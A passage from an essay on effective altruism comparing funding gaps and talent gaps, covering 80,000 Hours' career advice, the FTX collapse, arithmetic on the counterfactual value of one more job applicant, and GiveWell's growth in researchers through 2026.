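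This is a reason not to rely on charities to say when they have enough funding, and it helps explain why they so often disagree with evaluators about whether they do. But the model contains no data, so it can't show how much weight real charities give each other's work.

### From funding gaps to talent gaps

Effective altruists have given similar advice about careers. 80,000 Hours, once best known for promoting earning to give, thought by 2015 that most of its readers could do more good in other ways. Good Ventures had billions of dollars to give away, and several causes that effective altruists favoured seemed to lack people who could spend the money well. In November 2015, Ben Todd argued in an 80,000 Hours article that readers should focus more on talent gaps than on funding gaps. An organisation has a funding gap if more money would let it do more good work, and a talent gap if it has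 the money but can't find the right people.

Many readers took this to mean that effective altruist organisations were desperate for staff. Three years later, 80,000 Hours published a list of misconceptions about the phrase and advised people to think twice before using it. It explained that the organisations needed particular skills and experience, and weren't short of keen graduates.

The gap between money and people seemed widest in 2021, when Todd's estimate of committed funds reached $46 billion. A large part of that belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the most famous person to have earned to give. In early 2022, the FTX Future Fund said it hoped to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps far more.

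FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The fund's staff resigned, and some people lost grants they had been counting on. Open Philanthropy paused most of its new commitments to work on the long-term future while it decided how much to raise its bar for grants. Within a few weeks of the collapse, causes that had seemed to lack people more than money were short of money.

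Anyone who had chosen a career because of the surplus was in a difficult position. A donor can send next month's gift to a different charity, but someone who has spent three years training for a research job can't easily become a banker. Forecasts therefore have to stay accurate for much longer to guide careers than to guide donations, but the funding forecasts described in the previous section were often badly wrong within a year.

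80,000 Hours still presents earning to give as a good choice for some people, especially those who suit a well-paid job and support projects that lack money, but most of its advice is about working on problems directly. Since 2025 it has focused on helping people make the arrival of advanced AI go well. New wealth from AI companies has revived the argument of 2021. If Anschell is right that funding will multiply by 2028, small donations will lose value relative to skilled work. But much of that wealth is again in the shares of a few companies in one industry, which makes it an uncertain basis for planning a 20-year career.

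### What employers and applicants report

Surveys in 2017 and 2018 tried to measure the staff shortage by asking leaders of effective altruist organisations how much money they would need to make up for losing a recent employee for three years. The average answers for senior staff were in the millions of dollars, many times their salaries. Readers could easily conclude that they should stop donating and apply for a job at one of these organisations.

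Applicants, however, found it hard to get jobs at effective altruist organisations. When Open Philanthropy advertised for research analysts in 2018, more than 800 people applied and it hired five. If each applicant spent just five hours on the process, together they spent about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work. Early the next year, a widely read post on the EA Forum described applying for 20 jobs at effective altruist organisations without getting any of them.

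The leaders and the applicants could both be right. Suppose a researcher lets a funder place $10 million a year at 8x that would otherwise have gone to programmes at 6x. Her work adds as much good as another $2.5 million donated at 8x:

$10 million × (8 − 6) ÷ 8 = $2.5 million

A leader who imagines losing her, with nobody to take her place, might reasonably give that figure. But suppose the runner-up for her job could have placed the same money at 7.8x. Then hiring her instead of him adds only as much as a $250,000 donation at 8x:

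$10 million × (8 − 7.8) ÷ 8 = $250,000

If she could earn enough in another job to donate $300,000 a year at 8x, she would do slightly more good by taking that job and leaving the research to the runner-up. The surveys asked about people whom employers had already chosen from many applicants, so the answers are very weak evidence of the value of one more applicant.

An organisation can also run short of people to manage new staff. If each manager can train three new researchers a year, a team with four managers can take on 12, however many good candidates apply. A thirteenth might hold back the others by taking up time they need. The shortage is worst in organisations that spend most of their money on salaries. A charity that distributes bed nets can use an extra $1 million to buy more nets, while a research group may have to wait until it finds someone who can lead another team.

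Hiring can also move people from one good organisation to another. If GiveWell recruits a malaria researcher from a charity it funds, the world gains only the difference between what she does in the two jobs, minus whatever the charity loses while it looks for a replacement. The gain is larger if her previous work was much less useful. None of the surveys measured this. Such moves affect estimates of a talent gap in the same way that shifted donations affect estimates of what an appeal raises.

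### GiveWell's researchers

A shortage of researchers can limit how much money an organisation can use well, as GiveWell found in 2021. It had 17 researchers in 2019 and 22 by late 2021, and it asked readers to think of people they knew who might suit its research jobs.

GiveWell's additional researchers helped develop programmes as well as write reports, because good programmes seldom arrived ready to fund. A $28 million grant to Malaria Consortium for nets in Nigeria grew out of a much smaller grant to work out what was possible. GiveWell also recommended $1 million for a malnutrition programme before it recommended larger grants in that field. It had begun to hire more people with previous experience, after earlier relying mainly on training junior staff. Each researcher could also do more because large organisations became more willing to work with GiveWell as it gained money and influence.

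GiveWell's research team grew from 38 people to 79 between mid-2024 and mid-2026. GiveWell says this growth has let it look into more programmes, including subjects it had seldom studied, such as medical oxygen and clinics that run out of essential medicines. A dedicated vaccination team now studies why children miss their vaccines, whereas GiveWell previously concentrated on funding particular programmes. Its malaria team expects to direct nearly three times as much money in 2026 as in 2025.

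| | Late 2021 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 22 | 79 |
| Grants expected for the year | $450 million | About $1 billion |
| Grants per researcher | $20 million | $13 million |

Each researcher now accounts for less money than in 2021. That could mean returns to staff are diminishing, but the newest researchers may not have found their first large grant yet, and some are working on programmes for later years. The comparison also doesn't measure whether the grants are better. A researcher who stops GiveWell from making a bad $20 million grant may do more good than one who finds a mediocre use for another $20 million.

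The hiring doesn't fully explain the growth in grants either, because GiveWell also lowered its funding bar in 2026 and expected far more money. Without that money, the larger team would have found programmes that nobody could fund, which is close to what happened in 2022. But GiveWell kept hiring while money was short, going from 22 researchers in late 2021 to 38 by mid-2024, so when Coefficient Giving offered it $1 billion, it already had people who knew how to use the money. An organisation that hires only after the money arrives may have to hold it for years or spend it badly.

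A reader who wants to help can apply for such a job without risking her career. GiveWell will hire her only if it judges her better for the work than the other applicants, and if it turns her down, she has lost some hours and can keep donating from her current job.
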